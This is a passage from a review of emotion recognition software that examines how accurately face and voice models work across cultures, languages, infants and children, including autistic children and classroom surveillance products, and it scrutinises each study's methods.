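The largest study supporting the view that facial expressions are universal measured them with emotion recognition software. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) analysed 6 million videos from 144 countries to test whether the same expressions occur in the same situations around the world.

To build a network that could label expressions, the researchers first had English-speaking raters in India label 186,744 video clips of one to three seconds, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. Cowen and Prasad's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) reports that the raters chose from 28 categories and that the study concentrated on the 16 the network recognised best, including amusement, awe, pain and triumph.

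A second network labelled the situation in 3 million of the videos, such as a wedding, a practical joke or a fireworks display. The researchers calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each situation in each of 12 world regions, then compared these patterns between regions. On average, 70% of the pattern in any region was shared across the world, and neighbouring regions tended to be more alike than distant ones. For the other 3 million videos, the software inferred the situation only from titles and descriptions, so that people's expressions couldn't affect the label. The result was similar but slightly weaker.

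The 70% figure measures how similar the regions are to each other, not how often the software labels a Brazilian or a Korean face correctly.

Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study, objected that all the raters came from one culture and chose from a list of emotion words. If they called a tight-lipped smile "contentment", the network would label that smile "contentment" in every country. The study could then show that tight-lipped smiles are common at weddings in both Brazil and South Korea, but not whether Koreans see contentment or politeness in them. This objection doesn't undermine the finding that similar movements occur in similar situations, but the claim that people everywhere would give those movements the same meaning needs other evidence.

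Cowen and Prasad report that the network performed consistently across demographic groups on a separate set of images. But that set used similar expression labels, so the test might miss a bias shared by both sets of raters. Cowen agreed with critics that the study doesn't reveal feelings, and told Scientific American that the same expression at a sports event might go with a more positive feeling in one culture than in another.

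A later study, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), addresses the objection about raters more directly. The researchers asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate expressions from photographs and to rate, in their own languages, what each one conveyed. A neural network trained on these ratings identified 28 dimensions of facial expression. Several of the researchers work for Hume AI, whose emotion service was discussed earlier, so they have a commercial interest in software being able to read meaning in expressions.

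### Speech models in a new language

*Vocal communication across cultures* notes that researchers have studied how people from different cultures hear emotion in voices far more than how they express it in their own. Geng and colleagues did some of both, and gave software the same task as human listeners.

Researchers took speech models already trained on large amounts of unlabelled Chinese or German and trained each one further on emotional clips in its own language. The clips covered four emotions (anger, happiness, sadness and neutral), so guessing would score 25%. They then tested each model in both languages. Six Chinese listeners who had never learned German and six Germans who had never learned Chinese did the same task on a smaller set of clips.

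| Who labelled the clips | Own language | Other language | Other language, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Chinese | 91% | 63% | 99% |
| Model trained on German | 99% | 52% | 84–88% |
| Chinese listeners | 80% | 73% | – |
| German listeners | 92% | 83% | – |

The models lost 29 and 47 percentage points when the language changed, while the listeners lost only 6 and 9. By the test at the start of this section, most of the models' loss comes from their narrow training and a small part from differences in expression.

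Some of the errors look cultural. The Chinese listeners often heard happy German speech as neutral, and the Chinese-trained model often classified it that way too. Happy speech had the highest average pitch in the Chinese recordings, while angry speech did in the German ones. A model that has learned from German speech to associate the highest pitch with anger could easily mislabel a happy Chinese speaker, and the German-trained model confused anger with happiness more often than the listeners did.

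The exact numbers deserve caution. Actors performed the emotions, and all the German recordings came from one man. The German-trained model was tested on the same voice it was trained on, so its 99% is higher than it would be on strangers. The Chinese recordings had ten speakers and also differed from the German ones in language, recording set-up and acting style, so it is unclear how much of the model's 47-point loss on them came from the language.

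The listener groups were also very small, and each person heard only 48 clips per language. The German listeners did better on the Chinese clips than the Chinese listeners did. A critic of the 2002 meta-analysis objected that it didn't check whether some groups' expressions were clearer than others'. The same problem applies here, because the German actor may have been unusually easy to understand. Averaging over both groups helps correct for this, and gives scores of about 86% on the listeners' own language and 78% on the other, an in-group advantage of about 8 points.

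In most of the tests in the table's last column, the researchers took a model trained on a lot of ordinary speech in one language and then trained it on emotional clips in the other. Training the model on emotional clips in the first language before retraining it in the other did not improve the results. The experiment therefore shows that a general speech model can learn to recognise emotions in a language it wasn't built for, given roughly 1,600 labelled clips, but it provides no evidence that training on angry speech in German helps a model recognise anger in Chinese.

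### Natural speech, and how much local data it takes

*How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* avoids several of these problems. It compares natural English podcast speech with Taiwanese Mandarin recordings that other researchers collected to match it, using the same labelling method. Models had to predict arousal, valence and dominance, with a maximum score of 1. On development data, a model trained on about 100 hours of English scored only about 0.05 to 0.1 below one trained on about 100 hours of Mandarin.

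Percentages on four emotions and agreement on a scale aren't directly comparable, but this loss looks much smaller than the one between Chinese and German. That fits the suspicion that much of the earlier large drop came from changing speakers and recordings.

The researchers then gave the English model small amounts of Mandarin. The table shows the CCC on the Mandarin test set:

| Scale | Trained on 100 hours of Mandarin | Trained on English, then on some Mandarin |
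|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.55 | 0.55 (10 hours) |
| Valence | 0.27 | 0.27 (20 hours) |
| Dominance | 0.09 | 0.11 (10 hours) |

For arousal, two hours of Mandarin were enough to match the 100-hour model. With only one or two hours of Mandarin, starting from the English model worked clearly better than training on Mandarin alone for all three scales.

Twenty hours of speech amounts to 9,747 clips, and the Mandarin collection used three to five raters for each, so a developer would still need roughly 30,000 to 50,000 individual judgements to reach a valence score of only 0.27. The baseline system for English podcasts described earlier reached 0.55 on its hardest test set. Local training closed the gap between the foreign model and the native one, but the native model was itself weak. The researchers suspect it was weak because the underlying speech model, WavLM, learned mostly from English.

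*EmoTale* found a similar gap between arousal and valence in acted speech. A model trained on English podcasts predicted arousal in close agreement with human ratings in Danish, German, Urdu and Greek, but its valence predictions matched consistently less well. This fits the earlier point that valence depends more on words. A call-centre tool that only flags agitated voices may therefore lose less accuracy in another country than one that tries to separate pleased customers from displeased ones.

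The same study shows why a high score in a foreign language can be misleading. Models trained on Danish recordings did better on a well-known German collection than on the Danish ones because the emotions in the German clips were unusually obvious. The collection's creators had kept only clips in which more than 80% of listeners recognised the emotion.

### A system that claims to ignore language

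The most optimistic result comes from Srivastava, Bhavnani and colleagues (2026), in *MAJIC*. Their system, trained on English, chose among six emotions and scored above 80% in nine other languages. It scored about 85% on languages whose rhythm and melody resemble those of English, and about 80% on tonally distinct ones such as Mandarin.

Unlike most products, it uses a motion sensor near the jaw joint as well as a microphone. The sensor picks up how the speaker moves to form words. In the main test, the full system had an F1 score of 91%, compared with 72% for the best version that used sound alone. The 20 participants acted out the emotions. All of them spoke fluent English, so they may have been more familiar with English ways of sounding angry or pleased than most speakers of those languages are.

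The system also adapts to each person. In the main evaluation, the researchers trained it on the other participants and then on a fifth of the new user's own recordings. If they did the same for the language test, which seems likely, the system had already been trained on how each person expressed anger before it was tested on them in a language such as Hindi or Mandarin. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for cultural variation and that the need for calibration could limit wide use. *MAJIC* is good evidence that the way one person expresses emotion carries over from one language to another, but much weaker evidence that the system would work on someone whose recordings it was not trained on.

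### Faces, ethnicity and general models

Inagaki, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions*, trained neural networks on photographs from face databases developed in different countries. They found that the facial movements making up the expressions differed between databases. A model trained on only one country's database may therefore learn a local version of each expression. Some of the differences could come from how each team told the people it photographed to pose.

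A model can also judge the same expression differently depending on the person's race. Nazanin Andalibi, an information scientist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that some algorithms keep associating negative emotions with Black faces no matter how much the person smiles. This would be a different failure from missing a cultural accent, because the expression itself doesn't vary. More data would help only if the people who label it don't share the bias.

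Recent general models still misread many faces, so whether they work across cultures remains an open question. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested such models without extra training. Four, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, were right on more than 60% of faces overall. On harder collections such as AffectNet, the best model was right on about 50%. Most models recognised over 80% of happy faces but almost no contemptuous ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on contempt, recognising about 20%. Models released since then may well do better.

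An overall score like this can hide a large gap between ethnic groups. If 85% of the faces in a test belong to one group, a model that is right on 64% of those faces and 40% of the rest still averages just over 60%. The 24-point gap is visible only when each group is scored separately, so a buyer should ask for separate scores. Tests on children, covered in the next section, have found an ethnic gap.

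*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) compared results across demographic and language groups for four models that process text, images, sound and video. Differences by age, gender, skin tone and country were fairly small for images and video. The models performed much worse overall on audio, with large gaps between age groups, genders and languages. They also often gave the same few answers regardless of the recording.

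The tasks included identifying people and activities, transcribing speech and recognising which language someone was speaking, so the results are only indirect evidence about emotion recognition. They still suggest that developers who add emotion recognition to a general voice assistant should test each language separately, because a model that has trouble telling languages apart is unlikely to detect subtle changes of tone in all of them.

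Training on local data improved speech emotion recognition, and researchers are now trying a similar approach with faces. *Beyond Universality* (2026) introduces a collection of face videos and a method for adapting expression models to culture. The speech results give some reason to expect local data to help with faces too, although they can't show how much would be needed.

Adapting systems to different cultures is also hard in practice because someone has to decide which culture each person belongs to. Gallant and colleagues note that studies often use nationality as a stand-in for culture and group very different people together under labels such as "East Asian". A product with a separate model for each culture would have to assign every user to a culture. A hospital in Toronto, for instance, would have to ask patients about their background or let the software guess it from their faces,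 and either answer might be a poor guide to how someone who grew up in two cultures shows distress.

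## How accurate are the systems on children?

Facial emotion recognition software trained on adults is about as good as untrained people at naming the expressions that young children pose for photographs. The same software does only slightly better than chance on videos of children reacting naturally. Tests on children's voices are rarer, and their results range from very good on acted recordings to near chance on spontaneous ones. Researchers rarely ask the children what they felt.

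The software could fail on children for the same two reasons it could fail on adults from another culture. Children likely express emotions differently, and the software likely learned from too few of them.

### What is different about children

Young children have rounder faces than adults, with larger eyes and smaller noses and jaws, so the same muscle movement looks different in an image. Children also learn to express happiness, sadness and anger earlier than fear, surprise and disgust, according to research cited in *A Comparative Analysis of Emotion-Detecting AI Systems* (Bryant and Howard, 2019). A four-year-old who tries to look disgusted may therefore make a face that few adults would recognise.

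Children's voices are higher than adults' because their vocal folds and vocal tracts are smaller. Adults raise their pitch when they are excited or angry, so a model trained on adult speech could mistake a calm child for an agitated one. Children's speech sounds and sentence structure also change quickly until age seven or eight, according to *Best Practices and Considerations for Child Speech Corpus Collection and Curation* (Hansen, Dutta and Grand, 2025). Young children mispronounce words and cut them short, for example saying "pee" for "pizza".

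Transcription errors matter for emotion recognition because judging valence, or how positive or negative an emotion is, depends heavily on the words. In *ChildVox*, a set of tests on the sounds children make, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained several speech models to transcribe children. The best one made about 15 errors per 100 words when pupils talked to a virtual science tutor, and 40 per 100 in conversations recorded during autism assessments. An emotion recogniser that relies on such a transcript would often use the wrong words.

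Developers also have few recordings of children to train on. Hansen and colleagues put the largest transcribed collection of American children's speech at about 230 hours, while the large adult collections contain around 30,000 hours each. Recording children requires parental consent and ethics approval, which can take months, and researchers' institutions may forbid them to upload the recordings to commercial transcription services. Collections with emotion labels are smaller still. The table shows the most relevant ones. Its information on the photographs comes from *Subjective ratings and emotional recognition of children's facial expressions* (Prada, Garrido and colleagues, 2018), on the videos from *A Neural Network Architecture for Children's Audio-Visual Emotion Recognition* (2023), and on the size of the speech collection from *Convolutional RNN* (2016).

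| Collection | Children | Ages | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFE | 154 | 2–8 | 1,192 photographs, seven expressions |
| NIMH-ChEFS | about 60 | 10–17 | 534 photographs, looking at the camera or away |
| Radboud Faces (child part) | 10 | school age | 240 photographs, eight expressions |
| EmoReact | 63 | 4–14 | 1,102 video clips of reactions to food, gadgets and other things |
| FAU Aibo | 51 | 10–13 | 9.2 hours of German speech to a robot dog |

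Most of the photographed children are white, including all ten in Radboud and 55 of the 60 in NIMH-ChEFS. CAFE is the most racially mixed, and half of its children are white.

### Five face models on photographs of children

The most thorough test is an audit by Hallmen and colleagues, published in October 2026. They ran the five open face models whose adult scores appear earlier on the same pictures, with the same scoring. They found no record that any of the five had been trained on a dedicated collection of children's faces. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each model labelled with the intended expression. ChildEFES is another collection of children's expressions, some posed and some induced.

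| Model | Radboud (80 photographs) | ChildEFES (158) | NIMH-ChEFS (533) | CAFE (1,192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoNet | 96.3 | 75.9 | 66.6 | 63.4 |
| EmotiEffLib | 95.0 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 63.7 |
| DDAMFN++ | 96.3 | 74.1 | 57.8 | 63.6 |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 88.7 | 60.1 | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| LibreFace | 66.2 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 57.5 |

Four of the five models did extremely well on the Radboud pictures, which show ten children making textbook expressions in a studio. All five did much worse on CAFE, where the expressions vary more and children may have their mouths open or closed. Hallmen and colleagues attribute the drop to CAFE's more natural faces. Age could also be a reason, since the CAFE children are two to eight years old and the Radboud children are older, and the study's design can't separate the two explanations.

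The study by Hallmen and colleagues also can't show how much worse the models are on children than on adults. The models' scores on the children's photographs in CAFE (49% to 64%) are close to those on adult photographs from the web (44% to 68%), but the web photographs are much less controlled. A fair comparison would need adults and children photographed in the same studio with the same instructions. The full Radboud collection would allow a small comparison of this kind, since it has 39 adults as well as the ten children. The researchers say they looked for failures shared by all the models and did not try to isolate the effect of age.

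People find the CAFE pictures hard too. Prada and colleagues report that 100 untrained American students, choosing among the same seven expressions, picked the intended one 66% of the time. The three best models were within three percentage points of that. The students were right most often on happiness (85%) and least often on fear (42%). The models also did poorly on fear, on average labelling 38% of the fearful faces correctly and 56% as surprised. A small child's attempt at a frightened face probably looks like surprise, so part of this error comes from the pictures.

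Older commercial products did no better. Bryant and Howard tested eight of them in 2018 on five sets of children's photographs, including Radboud, NIMH-ChEFS and CAFE. They first removed pictures on which too few people had recognised the intended emotion, so people were right more than 80% of the time on every emotion in those that remained. No product was right more than 80% of the time on more than two of the six emotions.

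Two of the products had been tested earlier on adults. Microsoft's service matched the intended emotion in 59% of the pictures of children and 61% of those of adults, while Sighthound's scored 62% on children and 76% on adults. The two tests used different photographs, so the comparison is only rough. Affectiva, which makes AFFDEX, reported accuracy above 90% for key emotions, but AFFDEX averaged 49% on the pictures of children and found no face in 15% of them.

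Microsoft's service also shows that a system that rarely applies a label can score well on one measure and poorly on another. Every child it labelled afraid was posing fear, but it identified only 16.5% of the fearful faces. At those rates, a school using it to look for frightened children would get no false alarms but would miss about five in six of them.

### Open mouths and South Asian children

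In the 2026 audit, the biggest problem was an open mouth. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on CAFE was 69% when the child's mouth was closed and 46% when it was open. Part of the gap arises because some expressions appear more often with an open mouth. After Hallmen and colleagues corrected for this, each model was still 10 to 21 percentage points less accurate on open mouths.

On open-mouthed faces, 65% of the models' errors were the label "surprised". The researchers sorted the faces into three equal groups by the strength of action unit 26, the jaw drop. The share of models that labeled a face "surprised" rose from 7% in the lowest group to 21% in the middle group and 51% in the highest. Software also measured the jaw drop, but two different programs gave nearly the same result.

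Mistaking an open mouth for surprise is a concern in classrooms, where children open their mouths to talk, laugh, yawn and read aloud, usually without being surprised. Averaging over a lesson wouldn't remove the error, because it consistently raises the "surprise" score. A talkative child would score higher than a quiet one every day.

The models also did worse on South Asian children, with 53% correct compared with 61% for white children and 60% for Black children. Skin tone is an unlikely cause because white and Black children had nearly equal scores. Hallmen and colleagues suspect that the training photographs contain too few South Asian faces. In support of this, the untrained students who judged the CAFE pictures were not systematically better or worse at judging any ethnic group, which suggests that the South Asian children's expressions were no harder to recognise.

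But only ten of the children are South Asian. Each has about eight pictures, so the gap between them and the white children amounts to roughly six photographs per model. The researchers compared many groups, by ethnicity, gender, age and gaze, so one difference of this size could easily arise by chance. All five models showed the gap, but they were trained on the same collection of adult photographs and tested on the same ten children, so their results aren't independent. The result is a good reason to test the software on more South Asian children, but it is too weak to support a figure for how much worse the software is on them.

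The gap was smaller for gaze, with accuracy six points lower on children who looked away from the camera than on those who looked into it. Accuracy did not differ clearly by gender, or between most ages within CAFE.

### Children who are not posing

Hallmen and colleagues also ran the models on two sets of videos of children reacting spontaneously. In one of them, LIRIS-CSE, each clip is labeled with one of six emotions. A program that always answered "happy" would be right on 34% of the clips. The five models were right on 30% to 42%, even though the researchers gave each model the time window that suited it best.

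EmoReact clips can have several labels at once, so the researchers measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a clip showing an emotion gets a higher score for that emotion than a clip that doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the emotions, the models reached 0.54 to 0.62. Happiness was the only emotion they detected appreciably better than chance.

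These models classify one frame at a time, and most frames of a spontaneous clip are neutral or in between expressions. The children also move and talk, and speech deforms the face more than the emotion does. The researchers tried using the frame in which the face moved most, expecting it to show the peak of the expression, but it usually showed the child in the middle of a word or turning their head. A model that follows the face over time might do better. Still, these videos are much closer than the photographs to what a camera in a classroom or playroom would record.

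In the same experiment, EmoNet's estimates of valence had a CCC of 0.68 on adult photographs like those it trained on, 0.22 on the EmoReact children, and 0.21 on videos of adults from a different source. The new kind of recording can therefore explain the whole drop for valence, and there is no sign that accuracy fell further because the subjects were children.

### Where the error arises, and a cheap repair

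In these models, the last layer of the network is the classifier, which chooses a label from the features. If each face is a point on a map, the last layer draws the borders between "happy", "afraid" and "surprised". The software could fail on children because the features put happy and frightened children in the same place, where no border could separate them. Or the features could separate the children well, but the borders could be in the wrong places because the network drew them for adults.

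To find out whether the fault lay in the models' features or in the borders they drew between emotions, Hallmen and colleagues kept each model's features unchanged, trained a new, simple last layer on photographs of 108 CAFE children, and tested it on the other 46. Accuracy rose for every model. OpenFace 3.0, the worst of the five on these children, went from 48% to 86%, EmotiEffLib from 64% to 91%, and LibreFace from 59% to 75%. The features already contained most of the necessary information, so the main fault was in the borders.

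The new scores are well above the 66% that untrained adults reached on the same collection, but this doesn't mean that the software detects emotions in children that people miss. The new layer was trained on a hundred other children in the same studio, so it could pick up how children in this project tended to pose fear or disgust. The students who judged the pictures had no such practice.

This result suggests a simple fix. The researchers retrained only the last layer on a mixture of adult and child photographs, giving each child's picture ten times the normal weight so that the thousands of adult pictures didn't dominate the training. Compared with a last layer retrained on adults alone, accuracy rose by 21 to 27 points on CAFE and by 13 to 28 points on NIMH-ChEFS. Accuracy on adults fell by at most 1.5 points. For EmotiEffLib, accuracy on open-mouthed children rose from 49% to 85%, and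 false "surprised" labels on them fell from 38% to 7%.

Most of the gain came from the first 10 to 25 children. One person could collect and label the photographs of 25 children, about 190 in total, in a few days. Retraining more of the network worked less well, and it is slower and more expensive.

Retraining a model on some collections of children's faces doesn't reliably improve its accuracy on others. When the researchers retrained each model's last layer on three of the child collections and tested it on the fourth, two models improved by an average of 4 or 5 points, one stayed the same and two got worse. LibreFace lost 18 points on NIMH-ChEFS. In the models' internal representations, children's "afraid" faces differ from adults' in one direction in one collection and in another direction in the next. The camera, the lighting, the children's ages and the instructions probably all contribute.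 So there is no single set of boundaries between emotions that a company could use for children everywhere.

Hallmen and colleagues recommend retraining the software on a little data from the children and the setting where it will be used. This is realistic for a research laboratory that films every child under the same conditions, but harder for a product sold to hundreds of schools, because each school would need its own labelled photographs, and new ones whenever the cameras or the age group changed. The researchers also tested the retraining only on photographs labelled with the expression the child was supposed to make. Spontaneous video has no such label, so somebody would have to judge what each child was expressing before retraining could start.

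### Babies

Infants can't pose or answer questions, so researchers usually have people code their facial expressions from video. Noldus, the maker of FaceReader, sells a version for infants, Baby FaceReader, that it says automates this. Zaharieva, Salvadori and colleagues (2024), in *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds*, compared version 9 with human coders on 289 videos, each about two minutes long. The videos show 58 infants at home, face to face with their mother, their father or an unfamiliar woman. The coders labelled each moment positive, negative or neutral and agreed closely with one another (weighted kappa 0.83 at 4 months and 0.92 at 8 months).

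Baby FaceReader combines many action units into a single valence score. Zaharieva and colleagues tested this score and then tried individual facial movements:

| What the software measured | Distinction tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Overall valence score | Positive from negative or neutral | 0.81 |
| Overall valence score | Negative from neutral | 0.58 |
| Raised lip corners only | Positive from negative or neutral | 0.86 |
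| Lowered brows only | Negative from neutral | 0.79 |

The commercial formula detected smiles fairly well but was nearly useless for telling an unhappy baby from a calm one. A single facial movement worked better for both tasks. The researchers also tested combinations of movements that earlier studies had linked to infant emotions, such as pouting with lowered brows, but these weren't reliable either.

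The study's conditions partly disadvantaged the software. Noldus designed it for infants aged 6 to 24 months, so the four-month-olds were too young for it. The researchers also stopped filming when a baby became extremely distressed, and 20 recordings are missing because of fussiness, so the remaining negative expressions may have been mild. The coders could also hear the sound and see the adult's side of the interaction, which the software could not.

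The coders defined a positive expression as a smile, and a smile as raised lip corners. The good result for smiles, an AUC of 0.86, therefore shows that the software can detect this movement, but neither the coders nor the software could check whether the baby was happy.

Other infant researchers have acted on this finding. *Facial affect and arousal as a complement to gaze measures*, which describes an experiment on how infants perceive speech sounds, analyzed raised lip corners and lowered brows alongside Baby FaceReader's valence score. It did so partly because these movements agreed better with human coders, and partly because free tools can measure them, whereas Baby FaceReader is expensive.

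The newest work on infants' voices is less encouraging. Feng and colleagues trained six speech and audio models to sort cries in one collection by cause: hunger, loneliness or discomfort. The best model had a macro-F1 of 0.33, which is what guessing would score if the three causes were equally common. In a second collection, where the models chose between hunger and anything else, the best score was 0.50, about the same as a coin toss.

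The labels may be part of the problem, since someone has to guess why a baby cried before a model can learn to identify the reason. The same models were far better at recognising the type of sound a child made. The best scored 0.72 at sorting young children's vocalisations into crying, laughing, speech-like syllables, other vocal sounds and unusable recordings. As with the babies' faces, software can describe the behaviour fairly well but is much worse at identifying the cause.

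### Children's voices

Research on emotion in children's speech has relied for more than fifteen years on FAU Aibo, a collection of recordings that was also the basis for the field's first public contest in 2009. *On Laughter and Speech-Laugh, Based on Observations of Child-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes how the recordings were made. German children gave spoken orders to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. They thought it was obeying them, but a hidden operator controlled it. In some tasks the dog ignored the children and walked towards a cup that was supposed to contain poison, which provoked real exasperation.

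Five expert raters then labelled every word with one of 11 states. For short stretches of speech, researchers merged these into five classes: anger, emphatic, neutral, positive and "rest". The positive class is mostly the affectionate voice people use with babies and pets. Few of these classes match Ekman's list, because the children mostly talked to the dog neutrally, coaxed it or told it off.

Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2026), in *Why Tell an Audio Language Model What It Can Already Hear?*, tested three open general audio models on recordings of children from the school the contest set aside for testing. Guessing would give a UAR of 20%. Qwen2-Audio scored 20.6%, Qwen2.5-Omni 23.0% and Audio Flamingo 3 25.3%. On recordings of English-speaking adult actors, where guessing would give 25%, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 54.1% and Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75.4%.

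Most of this gap may have little to do with age. The children spoke spontaneously in German, while the adults acted in English. The classes also put a general model at a disadvantage, since it doesn't have the Aibo team's definitions of "emphatic" and "rest". Adding a written summary of each recording's pitch, loudness and voice quality to the instruction raised the scores on the children by only one to three points. The models tested were also fairly small, and the strongest current ones may do better.

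Researchers have done little to find out how accurate these systems are on children. In *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025) trained 43 audio models from different periods on FAU Aibo, a set of recordings of children, and on podcast speech. They found that progress had levelled off after large pretrained speech models appeared. They also point out that most researchers abandoned the Aibo recordings in the 2010s for collections such as IEMOCAP, which are smaller and consist of adults acting.

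Systems score much higher on acted recordings of children, just as they do for adults. *ChildVox* includes a test on a 2024 collection of children's speech with four emotions (anger, happiness, sadness and neutral). The best model, based on WavLM, had a macro-F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for BabyHuBERT, which was pretrained on recordings of children, and 0.53 for a model based on Whisper. So a model pretrained mostly on adult speech can do very well on children's speech after training on labelled examples, and pretraining on children's speech doesn't guarantee success.

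*A Neural Network Architecture for Children's Audio-Visual Emotion Recognition* cites an earlier study in which average accuracy was 93.3% for men, 89.4% for women and 83.3% for children. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) found no significant difference between adolescents and adults over 55. The two results are compatible because an adolescent's voice is already close to an adult's.

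None of these tests gives separate scores for five-year-olds and ten-year-olds, for example, which a nursery or toy company would need. The best hint comes from a related task, recognising who is speaking. *ChildAugment* (2024) took systems trained on adult voices, tested them on American schoolchildren, and found the most errors in kindergarten and first grade, at about five to seven years old. As children get older, their voices become more like the adult voices in the training data. Emotion recognition may well follow the same pattern, but it could be worse for the youngest, because they also have smaller vocabularies and less practice at showing what they feel.

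### Autistic children

Developers often propose emotion recognition as an aid for autistic children, whose expressions other people may find hard to read. But these children's facial expressions are often atypical and may be less closely timed to what they feel, so a model trained on other people's faces is also likely to misclassify them.

Kiejdo, Depka Prądzinska and Zawadzka (2025), in *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals*, used 99 videos of autistic children up to 12 years old singing, copying gestures and imitating expressions with a humanoid robot called Kaspar. FaceReader software analysed the children's faces, and a wristband recorded their heart rate, skin temperature and sweating. The researchers trained a separate model on each signal and a final model to combine the outputs. They chose this design partly because the wristband still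 supplied data when the software couldn't find a child's face.

The combined system gave the right label for 68% of the one-second intervals. The right label was the one chosen by at least two of three university students, who watched the videos and took the situation into account. If no emotion fitted, or if all three disagreed, the label was "other".

The 68% figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, some emotions are much more common than others in these recordings, which can inflate plain accuracy. Second, the system was scored against the students' impressions of children whose expressions are known to be hard for others to interpret. Nobody asked the children how they felt, which many of them would have found difficult to answer, but parents or therapists who knew them might have been better judges than strangers.

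Some autistic people speak few or no words, and their families often learn to interpret the sounds they make. Feng and colleagues tested models on a collection of such sounds from children and adults with neurodevelopmental conditions. The six labels included delighted, frustrated, dysregulated (overwhelmed and unable to settle) and making a request, so guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.17. The best specially trained model scored 0.51, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model with no extra training for the task, scored 0.22. The specialised model's score is far above chance, so the sounds carry information that software can learn. But about half of its labels would be wrong, and a carer who already knows the person would probably have little use for them.

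### Asking the children

*Association between facial expression and PTSD symptoms among young children* (Fujiwara, Mizuki and colleagues, 2015) compared results from the FaceReader software with children's own reports. The children came from two preschools near the part of Japan's coast struck by the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. They were six to eight years old by the time of the study, and many had lost relatives or homes or had seen the wave. The researchers wanted to know whether FaceReader could detect emotional numbing, a symptom of post-traumatic stress in which people feel and show less emotion. Young children find this symptom hard to describe in a questionnaire.

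Each child watched two minutes of nature scenes and then two minutes of the comedy *Mr. Bean* while a camera filmed their face. Of 35 children, 23 had usable recordings from both videos. Those whose parents reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress had neutral faces for more of the comedy (p = 0.049) and sad faces for less of it (p = 0.016). Happy faces were not linked to symptoms.

The researchers also checked FaceReader against the children's ratings of their own feelings. Among 25 children who had experienced the disaster, the two were unrelated, with correlations of −0.27 for happiness, 0.03 for sadness and 0.16 for neutral faces. In such a small sample, the result for happiness is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.60 and 0.14, which is below even the weak average link of 0.30 between feelings and faces in the pooled studies described earlier.

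Among children who had not experienced the disaster, the correlations were spectacular, at 0.98 for happiness and 0.96 for sadness. The researchers took this as a sign that FaceReader works on children and that trauma breaks the link between face and feeling. However, the published p-values don't fit the nine children who were supposed to be in this group. With nine children, a correlation of 0.96 would have a p-value well below 0.001, but the paper gives 0.040. For exactly four children the p-value is simply 1 minus the size of the correlation, and all three published results fit that rule:

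| Feeling and expression compared | Correlation | Published p-value | p-value for four children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and happy face | 0.98 | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| Sadness and sad face | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| Amusement and neutral face | −0.94 | 0.063 | 0.06 |

The analysis seems to have used only four children. Four points often fall close to a line by chance, so these figures are very weak evidence that the software can identify what any child is feeling. The comparison between the two groups can't support a claim about trauma either.

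FaceReader's labels also look odd. The software classified the children's faces as sad 36% of the time while they watched clouds, waterfalls and fields of flowers, and 25% of the time while they watched *Mr. Bean*, which they rated 3.9 out of 5 for amusement. Some of the children may have been sad, given what they had been through. But a child quietly watching a screen often has a slack face with slightly lowered lip corners, and software trained mostly on adults could easily label that "sad". If so, the link between stress symptoms and less time with a "sad" face may reflect how the children's faces look at rest.

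## Where are the systems used on children, and what benefit has been shown?

Schools, therapists and researchers have used emotion recognition on or around children, but there is little evidence that the emotion labels themselves helped any child. The best study is a randomised trial of smart glasses for autistic children, which found a modest improvement in social skills that faded within weeks. The glasses labelled the facial expressions of parents and therapists, not the children's. Several toys and robots sold as emotional companions do nothing that requires emotion recognition.

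Products that use emotion recognition nearly always combine it with something else, such as adaptive homework, encouraging messages or games with a parent. Comparing children who have the product with children who don't therefore can't show what the emotion labels contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to give another group the same product with the labels switched off or shuffled. For example, if an app that encourages children when they look frustrated works no better than one that sends the same messages at random, detecting frustration adds no benefit. Neither the trial of the glasses nor the most cited recent study in education included this comparison.

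### Cameras in the classroom

The best-known early example is Hangzhou No. 11 High School in eastern China, which in 2018 installed cameras from the surveillance company Hikvision that scanned the class every 30 seconds. The software sorted pupils' expressions into categories such as happy, angry and surprised, and also logged behaviour such as reading, writing or slumping on a desk. One pupil told reporters of feeling watched all the time and so no longer daring to be distracted. If that was the main effect, cameras without the software might have worked just as well.

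In Hong Kong, the start-up Find Solution AI sells 4 Little Trees, a homework and testing platform that uses the camera on a pupil's computer or tablet. CNN (2021) reported that the platform measures points on the face and identifies emotions including happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and fear. It cost $10 to $49 per pupil per course, and the number of Hong Kong schools using it had grown from 34 to 83 in a year. Many lessons were online at the time because of the pandemic, so those figures are a poor guide to its use in 2026.

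The founder, Viola Lam, is a former teacher who didn't find out that some pupils were struggling until their exam results arrived. She argues that the software lets teachers step in earlier. Ka Tim Chu, a vice principal who used it, said it can monitor every pupil in a large class, which a teacher can't do.

Lam told CNN that the software is 85% accurate and that pupils who use it do 10% better in exams. Neither figure came with a description of how the company had measured it. Showing that the software improves exam results would require comparing its users with similar pupils who didn't use it, since schools that pay for it may differ from other schools in many ways.

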